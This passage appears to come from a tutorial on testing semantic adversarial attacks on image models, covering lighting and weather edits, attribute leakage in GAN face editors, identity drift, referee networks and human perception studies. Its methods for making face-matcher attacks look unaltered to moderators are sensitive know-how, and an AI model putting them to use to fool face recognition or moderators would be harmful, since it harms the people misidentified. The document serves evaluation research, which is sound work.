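| Fog | Visibility recorded near the site | Density that jumps between neighbouring pixels |
| Rain | Millimetres per hour, with streaks matched to real footage at that rate | Heavy streaks over a dry road |
| Daylight | Sun positions that occur at that latitude, and cloud cover | Sun from a direction it never reaches |
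| Indoor light on a face | Positions and brightness of lamps that could stand there | Light from inside a wall or the floor |

Weather records limit the test to conditions that the system will meet, and human viewers keep the labels fair. Within those limits, the tester can draw β at random from the records to estimate how often the detector will fail in an ordinary year, and can search the same range for the worst case. An error that only the search finds may still matter to someone facing a deliberate attacker, who can change the lighting but not the weather.

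### Whether the failures recur outside the computer

The most direct way to test a lighting attack is to reproduce the light physically. Zhang and colleagues photographed one volunteer, computed an adversarial light, and had a robotic arm move a bulb until its light on the face matched the computed one. FaceNet's similarity score against a reference photograph of the volunteer fell from 0.71 to 0.31 in the edited picture, but only to 0.59 in the new photograph, so the real lamp produced 30% of the predicted drop. A single bulb can't reproduce every pattern that nine weights can describe, and a real face also casts shadows that the editor left out. A test on one volunteer can't show whether 30% is typical.

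Wang and colleagues copied the main outlines of MIRAGE's patterns in pavement chalk on a closed road. Even these rough copies removed boundaries from MapTR's output or added them, as predicted. This shows that the shapes can mislead MapTR on a real road, but chalk lines have hard edges, so the test is poor evidence that a shadow or a puddle would do the same. The researchers also report similar failures in unedited nuScenes scenes and in their own footage. This evidence is more relevant to weather, and a comparison of how often MapTR fails on wet and dry stretches of the same road would strengthen it.

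Training results offer indirect evidence that lighting found by search has something in common with real lighting. Liu and colleagues took 500 photographs of oranges under patterns of light from a projector and used them to test classifiers trained on a standard set of small images. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 4.6%. Adding 100 rendered images under random lighting to the training set raised accuracy to 40.4%, while adding 100 under searched lighting raised it to 65.8%. But every test photograph showed an orange, so part of the gain could come from the classifiers becoming more likely to answer "orange".

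*Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) used that editor to add fog, rain, snow and night to training pictures. Detectors trained on these pictures performed better in bad weather, both in a driving simulator and on real photographs. Schmalfuss and colleagues likewise found that motion estimates became more robust to weather effects after training on random weather that had not been optimized to fool the model. Synthetic weather is therefore realistic enough to be useful for training, but a particular picture that fools a detector may still have no counterpart on the road.

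Real test sets are often too small to confirm modest effects found with synthetic fog. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), Foggy Driving, a set of real photographs in fog, has 101 images. If a detector failed on 20% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 points either way, too wide to confirm such an effect. A tester with access to the site can get better evidence by using a fixed camera to record the same street in clear air and in fog while an instrument logs the visibility. The tester then adds synthetic fog of the same density to the clear pictures. If the detector misses parked cars in the synthetic fog but finds the same cars in the real fog, the image editor caused the misses.

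## Measuring what else the edit changed

Testers can compare synthetic fog with real fog, but they seldom have a real photograph that matches an edited face. They usually have to measure the edited image itself to find out what else the edit changed.

### Why one control moves several attributes

One cause is that some attributes occur together in the training photographs. In celebrity portraits, older men wear glasses more often than young women do, so an editing model learns glasses together with some signs of age and gender. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured this in PGGAN, a GAN trained on CelebA-HQ's celebrity portraits. They scored 500,000 generated faces with an attribute predictor, then fitted a flat boundary in the latent space for each attribute to get its direction.

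The dot product of two such directions, each of length 1, is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. The conference version, *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), gives 0.38 for age and glasses, 0.49 for age and gender, and 0.52 for gender and glasses. In the paper's examples, ageing a face tended to make it look male, and adding glasses changed both age and gender. Smiling was almost unrelated to gender in CelebA-HQ but not in FFHQ, another portrait collection, so adding a smile can leave gender almost unchanged in one editor but alter it in another.

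Entanglement also comes from the latent code, because one list of numbers has to describe the whole face. In StyleGAN's W+ space, each number affects all the style channels of a layer. Wu and colleagues say this is why changing a single number usually alters several attributes.

When a control changes more than the attribute it is named for, the attack's search favours side effects that help fool the classifier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "blond hair" control lowers a classifier's score for "female" by 0.1 through the hair and by another 0.4 because it slightly widens the jaw. A "smile" control with no side effects lowers the score by 0.3. The search favours the hair control because it lowers the score by 0.5 in total, although four fifths of that comes from the jaw.

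Newer editors still have these faults. *LatRef-Diff* (2026) shows several competing editors altering glasses when aging a face, and one of them, VecGAN++, also changing gender. *AttDiff-GAN* shows two competing editors changing the apparent gender when removing a smile, and others altering gaze, earrings or the background. Both papers use these images to promote their own editors, so the images show that such leakage happens but not how often.

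### Scoring every attribute after each edit

A tester can run a classifier for each of many attributes before and after an edit and compare the scores. Wu and colleagues turned this into a measure called Attribute Dependency:

1. Choose faces that lack the attribute, such as faces without much grey hair.
2. Strengthen the edit until the grey-hair classifier's score has moved by a fixed amount, so that all the editors under comparison make equally strong edits.
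3. Record how far the score for every other attribute moved, and divide each change by that score's standard deviation over a large set of generated faces.
4. Take the average change and the largest one.
5. Repeat the measurement without an edit, changing only the generator's noise maps, which slightly alter the texture of hair and skin.

The last step shows how much the classifiers' scores vary when nothing important has changed. The largest change matters because the average can hide a serious side effect. If one of 30 other attributes changes by 1.5 standard deviations and the rest don't change, the average change is only 0.05 standard deviations. A tester should also take the absolute value of each change before averaging, so that rises and falls don't cancel out.

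Wu and colleagues use the classifier's raw score because the probability computed from it barely changes when it is close to 0 or 1. Raising the raw score from 4 to 6, for example, raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

The results fit in a table with one row for each control. These numbers are invented:

| Control moved | Glasses | Age | Gender | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, new noise only | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
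| Glasses | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Age | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Smile | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

In this example, the glasses control raises the age score by 0.60, but the age control hardly affects the glasses score. Shen and colleagues found the same asymmetry in PGGAN. The dot product cannot show this asymmetry because it is the same in either order.

The table doesn't show whether the face really aged. Google's StylEx study found that glasses were the leading attribute for an age classifier, so an age score may rise because of the glasses alone. A tester can check this by running the age classifier on real photographs of people with and without their glasses. If the score is also about 0.60 higher with glasses in those photographs, the rise comes from how the classifier scores glasses, and the editor may have changed nothing else.

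Wu and colleagues found similar faults in classifiers trained on CelebA, which could miss lipstick on a man or grey hair on a woman. An edit that changes apparent gender can therefore change the lipstick score even if the lips stay the same. The table also leaves out attributes that have no trained classifier, such as a scar or the shape of an ear.

### Checking that the person is the same

To measure identity drift, a tester runs the source and the edited image through a face-recognition network and compares the two resulting vectors. Shen and colleagues report the difference on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less alike:

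| Attribute edited | PGGAN | StyleGAN, Z space | StyleGAN, W space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Age | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Glasses | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Head pose | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Gender | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Editing in W preserved identity better than editing in Z for every attribute except pose. But these figures include the effect of the intended edit as well as any unintended changes. Glasses cover part of the face, so adding them would change the network's vector even if the editor altered nothing else. Comparing photographs of the same people with and without real glasses would show how much of the 0.37 to expect from a perfect edit.

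Using the source as the reference can also make the comparison too easy, as it does for human judges. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) instead compares each edited picture of a celebrity with a set of reference photographs. It takes the highest similarity and measures how far it drops over successive edits. Taking the highest value is lenient because the edited face has to resemble only one reference.

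An average similarity score can hide a few edits that make the face look like a different person. If 90 edited faces score 0.80 and 10 score 0.10, the average is still 0.73. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) therefore also reports a match rate, the share of outputs whose similarity to the enrolled person passes a chosen threshold. In this example, the match rate would be 90% at a threshold of 0.40.

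High similarity may also mean that the editor did very little. To correct for this, *LaTo* (2025), which presents a face editor, compares the size of the actual change, r, with e, the size that a vision-language model predicts from the instruction. It subtracts a penalty of about ((e − r)/e)² from the identity similarity. If the similarity is 0.95 but the change is only 0.1 when the predicted size was 0.4, the penalty is 0.56 and the final score is 0.39. In a user study, differences in the corrected score did not match people's perception 7% of the time, compared with 46% for the uncorrected ArcFace similarity.

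The corrected score is useful for choosing an editor, but it combines identity similarity and edit strength. A low score can mean either that the edit made the face look like a different person or that the requested smile never appeared, so an attack test should report the two measurements separately.

### Looking outside the edited region

Some edits should affect only part of the image. A tester can mark that part with a mask m, which is 1 where change is allowed and 0 elsewhere, and measure the average change in the rest:

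D = Σ (1 − m) · |x′ − x̂| / Σ (1 − m)

Here x′ is the edited image and x̂ is the unedited reconstruction. Comparing x′ with x̂ excludes errors that were present before the edit.

This measure can detect changes for which no classifier exists, but it doesn't show whether they matter. If an ear fills 0.5% of the outside area and the editor changes its pixels by 40% of the pixel range, D is 0.2%. Brightening the whole outside area by 0.2% of the range gives the same D. A map of the differences, or the largest change in any small patch, would distinguish the two cases.

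D also doesn't measure changes inside the mask, such as eyes that change shape behind the new glasses. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026) cites ALE-Bench, a benchmark that measures leakage inside and outside the target separately. Some changes outside the target are correct, since a real smile lifts the cheeks and real glasses cast shadows. The mask should include the areas that the attribute would affect on a real face.

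### When the referee shares the attacked model's errors

A tester with thousands of images may use a second network to check whether each edited image still shows the same person or class. This works only if the second network doesn't make the same mistakes as the attacked model.

Qiu and colleagues attacked four face matchers trained on the same collection of photographs. They made images to fool a 50-layer matcher under a strict threshold, then tested them on the other three under a looser one. The images fooled a 101-layer matcher trained with the same loss 87.4% of the time, and two matchers trained with a different loss 69.3% and 61.7% of the time. But images made against the 101-layer matcher worked best on one of the matchers trained with a different loss, so a tester can't judge how similar two networks are from their descriptions alone.

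Suppose an attack makes a matcher reject true photographs of Anna, and the tester uses a similar matcher as the referee. The referee may reject the photographs too, and the tester will then record identity drift even though people still see Anna. If 60 of 100 errors are real and the referee wrongly rejects 70% of those, or 42, the tester will count only 18 real errors. A similar referee therefore makes this attack look weaker than it is.

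When a network's score guides the search for adversarial images, as the second classifier's did in Dai and colleagues' work, checking the results with the same network can pass images in which people would see a different class. An identity loss carries the same risk, so the images should be checked with a network that wasn't used to make them.

A better referee has a different design and different training data from the attacked model, and plays no part in the search. Its errors may still overlap with the attacked model's, so the overlap has to be measured. If each network errs on 10% of images and their errors are independent, both should err on about 1%. If both err on 6%, they share weaknesses. The test has to include attacked images, because networks that make different mistakes on ordinary photographs may still fail on the same adversarial ones. People also have to label a sample of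 the images to show which of the referee's decisions were wrong.

### Projecting one attribute direction off another

Shen and colleagues reduce entanglement by removing the part of one direction that points along another. Let n₁ be the direction for age and n₂ the direction for glasses, both of length 1. The new direction is

p = n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂.

Suppose the dot product n₁ · n₂ is 0.6. In two dimensions, n₂ can be (1, 0) and n₁ can be (0.6, 0.8). Then

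p = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8).

Since p · n₂ = 0, moving along p leaves the linear score for glasses unchanged. But p · n₁ is 0.64, so adding p to the code raises the linear age score only 64% as much as adding n₁ did. To restore the full edit, the attacker has to add 1.56 times p, which moves the code a distance of 1.25 instead of 1. If n₁ · n₂ were 0.9, the distance would be 2.3. The distance matters because Shen and colleagues found that faces stopped looking like the same person when the code moved too far.

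To hold several attributes fixed, the attacker has to project off all of them together. Suppose the attacker wants to add glasses without changing age or gender. In PGGAN, the dot product is 0.38 between the glasses and age directions, 0.52 between glasses and gender, and 0.49 between age and gender. Subtracting the age and gender projections separately would overcorrect, because those two directions overlap. The resulting direction would have a dot product of −0.25 with age and −0.19 with gender, so adding glasses would also make the face younger and more feminine. Shen and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the projection onto the plane that contains both the age and gender directions.

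Even a correct projection guarantees only that a linear score stays the same, and that score only roughly indicates what appears in the generated image. In PGGAN, the boundary for glasses agreed with the attribute predictor on 95.6% of clear cases but on only 80.1% of all generated faces, though some of the disagreement may come from errors in the predictor.

In StyleGAN's W space, ageing a face can add glasses even though the age direction is almost perpendicular to the glasses direction. Projecting the glasses direction out of the age direction therefore subtracts almost nothing, and the glasses still appear.

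A curved boundary could produce this result. Suppose u is the code's position along the glasses direction and v is its position along the age direction. The generator draws glasses whenever u + v²/2 is greater than 1. If the code starts at u = 0 and v = 0, an edit that moves v to 2 leaves u and the linear score for glasses unchanged. But u + v²/2 rises from 0 to 2, so the older face wears glasses. A tester therefore has to score the finished image rather than rely on a score calculated from the code.

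### Local channels, masks and identity losses

Wu and colleagues looked for channels in StyleGAN2's style space that each affect only one region of the image. They generated 1,000 faces, computed where each channel altered the image, and compared those areas with a map of the hair, mouth and other regions. Of the 6,048 channels that control the generator's features, 1,871 consistently affected one region, and more than half of these affected clothes or hair.

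To find a channel for a named attribute, they compared the average style values of portraits with that attribute to the average for all portraits. Between 10 and 30 examples were usually enough, whereas InterFaceGAN needs about 20,000 labelled faces. At equal edit strength, editing the single channels for gender, grey hair and lipstick changed other attributes and identity less than using InterFaceGAN or GANSpace, another method of finding directions. InterFaceGAN's lipstick edit sometimes produced a noticeably different person, and its grey-hair edit added wrinkles.

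The main limitation is the choice of attributes. Wu and colleagues found clean channels for 16 of 26 attributes, including smiling and glasses, but none for the other ten, which include youth, chubbiness and high cheekbones. Wrinkles, grey hair and glasses each have their own channel, so a tester who wants to age a face this way must decide which of them count as ageing. This decision makes the test easier to interpret.

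With real photographs, optimising the code directly in style space gave the closest reconstructions but the worst artefacts after editing. Wu and colleagues got better results by starting from an encoder's estimate and optimising for only 50 steps.

A mask gives a firmer guarantee that the rest of the image is unchanged, because the editor can copy every pixel outside the mask from the source. According to *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026), a study of diffusion editors, a hard mask prevents leakage but can leave a visible seam, and blending the seam may reintroduce leakage. In an attack test, the attacked model may be reacting to the seam instead of the edited attribute.

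*PRIVATEEDIT* (2026) hides the identifying part of a face before sending the picture to a commercial editor. The edited pictures had an identity similarity of 0.766 with the originals, compared with 0.389 when the editor received the unmasked face. Hiding the face suits edits to clothes or background, but it isn't much use for adding a smile.

Most remedies that preserve more of the source also limit the edit. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) compared several editors on CelebA-HQ portraits, using CLIP to measure how well each result matched the prompt:

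| Editor | Match with the prompt | Identity similarity |
|---|---|---|
| UltraEdit | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| TF-ICON | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| The paper's own mask-guided method | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| DragFlow | 0.55 | 0.98 |

DragFlow, which fixes everything outside the dragged region, preserved identity best but followed the prompt least. The paper says its own mask-guided method balances the two well, but InstructPix2Pix scored higher than that method on both. A mask around the face or mouth can't prevent unintended changes inside the masked area.

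An identity loss, like the one used in GAN inversion, can reduce drift inside the mask, but *Editing on the Generative Manifold* notes that such guidance sometimes weakens the edit. It adds that strong guidance and repeated edits increase drift.

*All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) tries to separate the attributes inside the model. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with only a few active features, and edits images through those features. Its example pictures show a smile that doesn't round the cheeks and an aged face that keeps its glasses. Testers worry about unintended changes like these, but a few chosen pictures are weak evidence that the method reliably avoids them.

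### Five images that locate the cause of an error

The measurements above show what changed, but not which change caused the error. For that, a tester can run the attacked model on five versions of every photograph:

1. **Source:** the original photograph.
2. **Reconstruction:** the editor's output with no edit requested.
3. **Plain edit:** the requested attribute at an ordinary setting chosen in advance.
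4. **Random edit:** a random setting of the same controls, within the range that the attack may use.
5. **Optimised edit:** the setting that the attack's search finds.

Joshi and colleagues ran only the first version and the last two, taking the worst of ten random edits.

The following numbers are invented. The edit adds glasses to a photograph of a person, and the attacked model is a face matcher that compares each version with a second photograph of the same person. An independent face network measures each version's identity similarity to the second photograph. The third column gives the largest change in any attribute other than glasses, in standard deviations.

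| Version | Errors in 200 | Largest other change | Identity similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 4 | – | 0.72 |
| Reconstruction | 10 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Plain edit | 26 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Random edit | 30 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| Optimised edit | 118 | 0.9 | 0.48 |

Reconstruction adds six errors, and ordinary glasses add another 16. Random settings add only four more, so the permitted range isn't especially difficult for the matcher. The search adds 88, which is most of the total. With ordinary glasses, the matcher is wrong 13% of the time, including errors that were there before the edit, so it would be wrong to report the 59% error rate as the effect of glasses alone. The added error counts are net differences, so the tester still has to follow each photograph through the stages.

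The other two columns show that unrequested changes tripled and identity similarity fell sharply, so the search may have gained its advantage by using the glasses control to reshape the face. The tester can check by repeating the search and rejecting any image whose side effects exceed those of the random edits. If the errors fall from 118 to 45, most of the search's advantage depended on the side effects. If they stay near 118, the search probably found a style of glasses that causes errors or a pattern that the measurements don't detect.

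If the errors had instead jumped to 100 at the reconstruction, the editor would be unsuitable for this test. A jump at the plain edit could mean that the matcher copes badly with glasses, or that the editor always changes the eyes when it adds them. Testing the matcher on photographs of people wearing real glasses would help to show which. A jump at the random edit would suggest that the range includes extreme settings, and the tester should look at the images made with those settings before attributing the errors to the matcher.

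As in the face-relighting test, a fair comparison needs a random edit about as large as the optimised one. This is easy with a single control for glasses. With Qiu and colleagues' 401,408 weights, random values between 0 and 1 largely average out to something close to a half-strength edit, so the tester has to match the overall size of the change as well as the permitted range. The number of attempts should match too. If the search tries 50 images per photograph, the tester should also report how often at least one of 50 random edits causes an error.

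## Asking people whether the label survived

Attribute scores and face-recognition networks can show that an edit changed more than it should have, but not whether it also changed the correct label. In most of these tests, the correct label is whatever people say it is, so a tester has to show people the edited images. What their answers prove depends on the question they were asked.

### Three questions that support different claims

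User studies of edited images often merge three questions:

| Question | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "What does this picture show?" | The model's new answer is an error | Whether a viewer would notice the edit |
| "Has anyone altered this picture?" | The image could get past a human moderator | Whether the model's answer is wrong |
| "Do these two photographs show the same person?" | The edit preserved identity | Whether other labels, such as expression, survived |

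Asking people whether an edited face still shows the same person checks the label for a face matcher, but not for a smile detector. An edit might turn someone who isn't smiling into a different person who also isn't smiling. If the smile detector then outputs "smiling", it is wrong, but the tester can't attribute the error to the one attribute that was supposed to change.

Researchers who attack text classifiers have faced the same problem. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) criticises studies that ask people how "similar" two sentences are, because people may call sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. It recommends asking directly whether the changes preserve the meaning. Asking about similarity can also mislead with portraits, because two sisters can look similar. *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Learning* (2019) describes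 a pilot in which ten people judged 50 celebrity portraits. The questions included whether the adversarial images were sound and whether they resembled the originals "perceptually or in meaning". A yes to the second question could mean either that the pictures look alike or that they show the same thing.

### Plausible faces and majority labels

In 2020, Qiu and colleagues tested how images from SemanticAdv, their StarGAN attack, looked to people. Participants saw a source photograph and its adversarial version for two seconds, then chose the one that looked more reasonable. The study collected 2,620 judgements from 77 people. If nobody could see a difference, participants would choose the adversarial image about 50% of the time. At the strictest matching threshold, they chose the SemanticAdv image in 39.14% of trials, compared with 30.27% for images from the Carlini-Wagner pixel attack.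 At a looser threshold, which allowed subtler changes, they chose the SemanticAdv image in 45.42% of trials.

If participants chose the original whenever they noticed something wrong and guessed otherwise, they noticed something in about 22% of the SemanticAdv trials and 39% of the pixel-attack trials. This supports the claim that SemanticAdv's images look more plausible than the pixel attack's. But nobody asked the participants whom the pictures showed, which is a serious gap for an attack meant to make one person match another. Participants could have picked a convincing portrait of a different woman over the original in every trial.

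In 2018, Song and colleagues asked paid workers to label the images that their attack generated from scratch. Five workers saw each image and chose from a list of all the labels, or "N/A" if the image wasn't legitimate or fitted none of them. The majority vote counted as the correct label. As a check, workers also labelled ordinary handwritten digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels. Judged by the majority votes, the attack succeeded on 91.1% of faces made to fool a gender classifier that had been hardened against pixel attacks.

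A separate test measured whether people could tell the generated digits from real ones. Workers shown one of each picked out the generated digit 76.8% of the time for one attacked classifier and 78.2% for another, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the digits kept their label, but people could often tell that they were synthetic. Neither test could measure faithfulness to a source image, because the digits were generated without one.

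A majority vote among five people is also a lenient test for ambiguous images. If 60% of all viewers would give an image its original label, the image has a 68% chance of getting at least three of the five votes. Requiring at least seven votes out of ten would reduce this to 38%.

In 2019, Poursaeed and colleagues also asked about labels and realism in separate experiments. The label study tested their attack on whole layers and found that nearly all of the StyleGAN images kept their original label. In the realism study, people judged 70.8% of the images with altered styles to be real, compared with 74.7% of unattacked StyleGAN images, so most of the doubts about realism were due to the generator rather than the attack.

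### Rating how altered an image looks

Fazlija and colleagues focused on visible alteration, using their framework, SCOOTER, to test six attacks with 346 participants. They started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that each showed a single ImageNet object, had no obvious retouching, and were correctly classified by the attacked model. That model was a ResNet-50 trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 4/255, so an attack had to make larger changes to fool it.

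Three of the attacks change colours:

- **SemAdv** shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image.
- **cAdv** recolours parts of the image with a colourisation network.
- **NCF** recolours each region, such as a wall or the sky, using colours that such regions have in real photographs.

The other three use diffusion models. Two, DiffAttack and ACA, are the 2023 attacks that change content without naming attributes. The third, AdvPP, samples from a diffusion model tuned to stay close to the source's content, and steers the samples towards an error.

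Each attack had its own group of 50 to 74 participants. They first had to pass a test for colour blindness and pick out the modified image in at least five of six pairs. They then rated 50 unedited and 50 attacked images, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six more items checked whether they were paying attention.

The recruitment notice read "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and participants could join a leaderboard. Under the instructions, unusual colouring counted as a modification. The ratings therefore come from people who were looking for edits, and someone scrolling past the same pictures would probably notice fewer.

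### Testing for equivalence

To claim that an attack is imperceptible, a researcher has to show that attacked and unedited images get nearly the same ratings. An ordinary significance test can't show this because it only measures evidence against the assumption that there is no difference. A small or noisy study may not produce such evidence even when the difference is large.

Suppose a small study finds that unedited images score 0.5 points higher than attacked ones, with a standard error of 0.3. The p-value is about 0.10, so the difference isn't significant at the 0.05 level. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 1.09, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a difference of a whole point. Treating "no significant difference" as a success would reward researchers for recruiting too few people, because small studies are more likely to miss real differences.

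An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the true difference is larger than a margin chosen in advance. This margin is the largest difference that would still count as negligible. Fazlija and colleagues used a margin of 0.2 points and a procedure called TOST ("two one-sided tests"). One test has to rule out that unedited images score more than 0.2 points above attacked ones, and the other that they score more than 0.2 points below. The attack passes only if both p-values are under 0.05, which is the same as the 90% confidence interval lying entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

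In the example above, the 90% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.99, so the attack fails. With many more participants, a study might find a difference of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.03. That difference is significant in an ordinary test (p = 0.008), but the attack passes because the 90% interval, 0.03 to 0.13, contains only differences too small to matter.

Fazlija and colleagues based the margin of 0.2 on how much average ratings vary between groups of participants. They repeatedly drew random groups of 50 from their first three studies, and the groups' average ratings of the unedited photographs stayed within about 0.2 of the overall average. The margin doesn't measure when a moderator would start to reject images, so a tester with a particular moderator in mind may need a different margin.

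### All six attacks failed

| Attack | Fooled the model | Rating, unedited | Rating, attacked | Gap | GPT-4o accuracy | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 89.1% | 1,329 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 90.2% | 548 |
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 94.7% | 147 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 88.7% | 696 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 29.5% | 1,865 |
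| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 61.4% | 793 |

Even AdvPP, the least noticeable attack, had a gap more than five times the margin. The p-value for the upper limit was 1.000 for every attack, so a test in the opposite direction would have given very strong evidence that the gap exceeds 0.2. A failed equivalence test alone would not prove that people can see the edits, because a small study can fail for lack of data.

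AdvPP received the better rating but fooled the model on only 241 of the 2,966 photographs, while NCF fooled it on about 2,735. Participants rated only images that had fooled the model, so the two attacks were rated on largely different sets of photographs. AdvPP may have succeeded mainly on those that needed little change.

The ratings of unedited photographs also varied, from 1.03 in the NCF study to 0.59 in the AdvPP study. Participants who saw more convincing edits apparently became less sure about real pictures. This difference is twice the margin, so each attack needs its own baseline of unedited photographs rated by the same people.

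The hardened model probably made the edits more visible. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that the colour attacks' results looked worse than the examples in the original papers, and suggested that fooling this model may have required stronger changes. The original papers may also have chosen flattering examples. An attack on an undefended model might come closer to passing. A seventh study covered GA-DMI-FSA, which makes images using other models and relies on those images fooling the target model too. It fooled the ResNet-50 on 3.6% of photographs, and its images had a gap of 1.01, so it also failed.

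### Replacing the participants with a model or a metric

Each study cost about $293. Having GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, rate as many as 2,966 attacked images would cost about $4.90. Fazlija and colleagues gave the model similar instructions and the same scale. They counted a rating as correct if it was positive for an unedited image or negative for an attacked one.

GPT-4o correctly judged 95.8% of unedited photographs and about 89% to 95% of images from four of the attacks, but only 29.5% of AdvPP's images. It rated AdvPP's images +0.50 on average, while people rated them −0.52. GPT-4o rarely rates a real photograph as modified, so it is usually right when it rates an image that way. But when it rates an image as real, that is poor evidence that people would agree, so an attacker can't rely on it to claim that an edit is imperceptible. GPT-4o is no longer a current model,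 and a tester who uses a newer one should first compare its ratings with people's.

Automatic quality metrics did worse. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them into one ranking, which placed NCF first and AdvPP second to last, even though people found NCF the most noticeable attack. NCF also had by far the best Fréchet distance, the kind of measure used for the FID scores in many attack papers.

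Sample size may explain part of this result, because Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small collections. AdvPP and SemAdv had the fewest successful images and the highest distances, while NCF had the most images and the lowest distance. The ranking may therefore reflect how often each attack succeeded as well as how its images looked.

Metrics that score one image at a time don't have this problem, but they also agreed poorly with people. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 such metrics, which compare an edited image with its source and include PSNR and the perceptual distance LPIPS. TOPIQ was the best overall. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, where 1 is perfect agreement, and between −0.06 and 0.14 for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA. A lower FID or perceptual distance in an attack paper is therefore weak evidence that people would find the images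 less suspicious.

### What the ratings mean for attribute edits

None of the six attacks edits named attributes with a GAN, so the results don't show how people would rate a StarGAN smile or a StyleGAN hairstyle. "SemAdv" in the table is a hue-shift attack that Hosseini and Poovendran published in 2018, not the StarGAN-based SemanticAdv that Qiu and colleagues tested on faces. The two are easy to confuse because, according to Fazlija and colleagues, Hosseini and Poovendran also called their attack SemanticAdv.

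Participants also never said what the images showed. Fazlija and colleagues include semantic preservation in their formal definition, but their experiments measured only perceived alteration. They describe ACA's results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, so the correct label may have changed in some of them. NCF's garish colours make images look altered, but a lizard with unnatural red patches may still plainly be a lizard. An attack's valid success rate therefore can't be inferred from its ratings.

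The participants had a median age of 29, and people living in South Africa were overrepresented. This probably has little effect on whether they spot a strange colour, but it could affect their judgements of age, gender or identity, where viewers may disagree more.

### From attack success to valid success

Text researchers already report a figure like the valid success rate. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives both the ordinary attack success rate and rASR, which counts only attacks where human readers think the altered sentence keeps its meaning. For a perfect attack, both rates would be high and almost equal.

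In this invented example, a tester edits each of 500 photographs once and counts any wrong answer from the model as a success. The model misclassifies 400 of the edited images. People still give the original label to 320 of those 400, and they judge 250 of the 320 to be unaltered. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals, which are standard for proportions.

| Rate | Count | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
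| Attack success | 400 of 500 | 80.0% | 76.3–83.3% |
| Valid success | 320 of 500 | 64.0% | 59.7–68.1% |
| Valid success that also looks unaltered | 250 of 500 | 50.0% | 45.6–54.4% |
| Label kept, among model errors | 320 of 400 | 80.0% | 75.8–83.6% |
| Looks unaltered, among valid successes | 250 of 320 | 78.1% | 73.3–82.3% |

A tester checking robustness should report the 64%, while an attacker who has to get past a moderator cares about the 50%. The 80% in the fourth row can be mistaken for a valid success rate, but it leaves out the 100 attempts that failed to fool the model. Song and colleagues' 88.8% for digits is the same kind of rate, because every digit they sent to the workers had already fooled the classifier.

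The rates in the last two rows can be multiplied with the attack success rate because each covers only the images that passed the stage before: 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.781 = 0.50. Rates that are each measured on all the images can't be multiplied this way. Suppose the tester had shown people all 500 edited images, and they gave the original label to 420 (84%). Multiplying 0.80 × 0.84 gives 67.2%, but the true valid success rate is 64%. The product is too high because all 80 label changes fell among the 400 images that fooled the model. This is a likely pattern, since an edit strong enough to change people's answer will often change the model's answer too.

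With all three rates, the uncertainty is much larger. The totals of 400, 420 and 360 are consistent with anywhere from 180 to 360 images passing all three tests, or 36% to 72%. Multiplying the three rates gives 48%, which is close to the true 50% only by luck. To find the actual overlap, the tester has to record the model's answer, the label and the alteration rating for each image. Different people should answer the two human questions, because being asked to look for signs of editing may make someone suspicious of the label too.

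The share of images that "look unaltered" also needs a baseline from unedited photographs. If people judge only 80% of those to be unaltered, 78.1% is close to the best any edit could achieve. If they judge 98% to be unaltered, the edits are much easier to spot.

The intervals in the table assume 500 independent attempts. If the tester had made ten edits of each of 50 photographs, and all ten edits of a photograph always gave the same result, the data would give only as much information as 50 independent attempts. The interval for the valid success rate would widen to about 50–76%. Real data would fall between these extremes. The tester can estimate the interval by resampling whole photographs, with all their edits, instead of single images. That interval still leaves out the uncertainty in the human labels, which is greatest for images where the vote was close.
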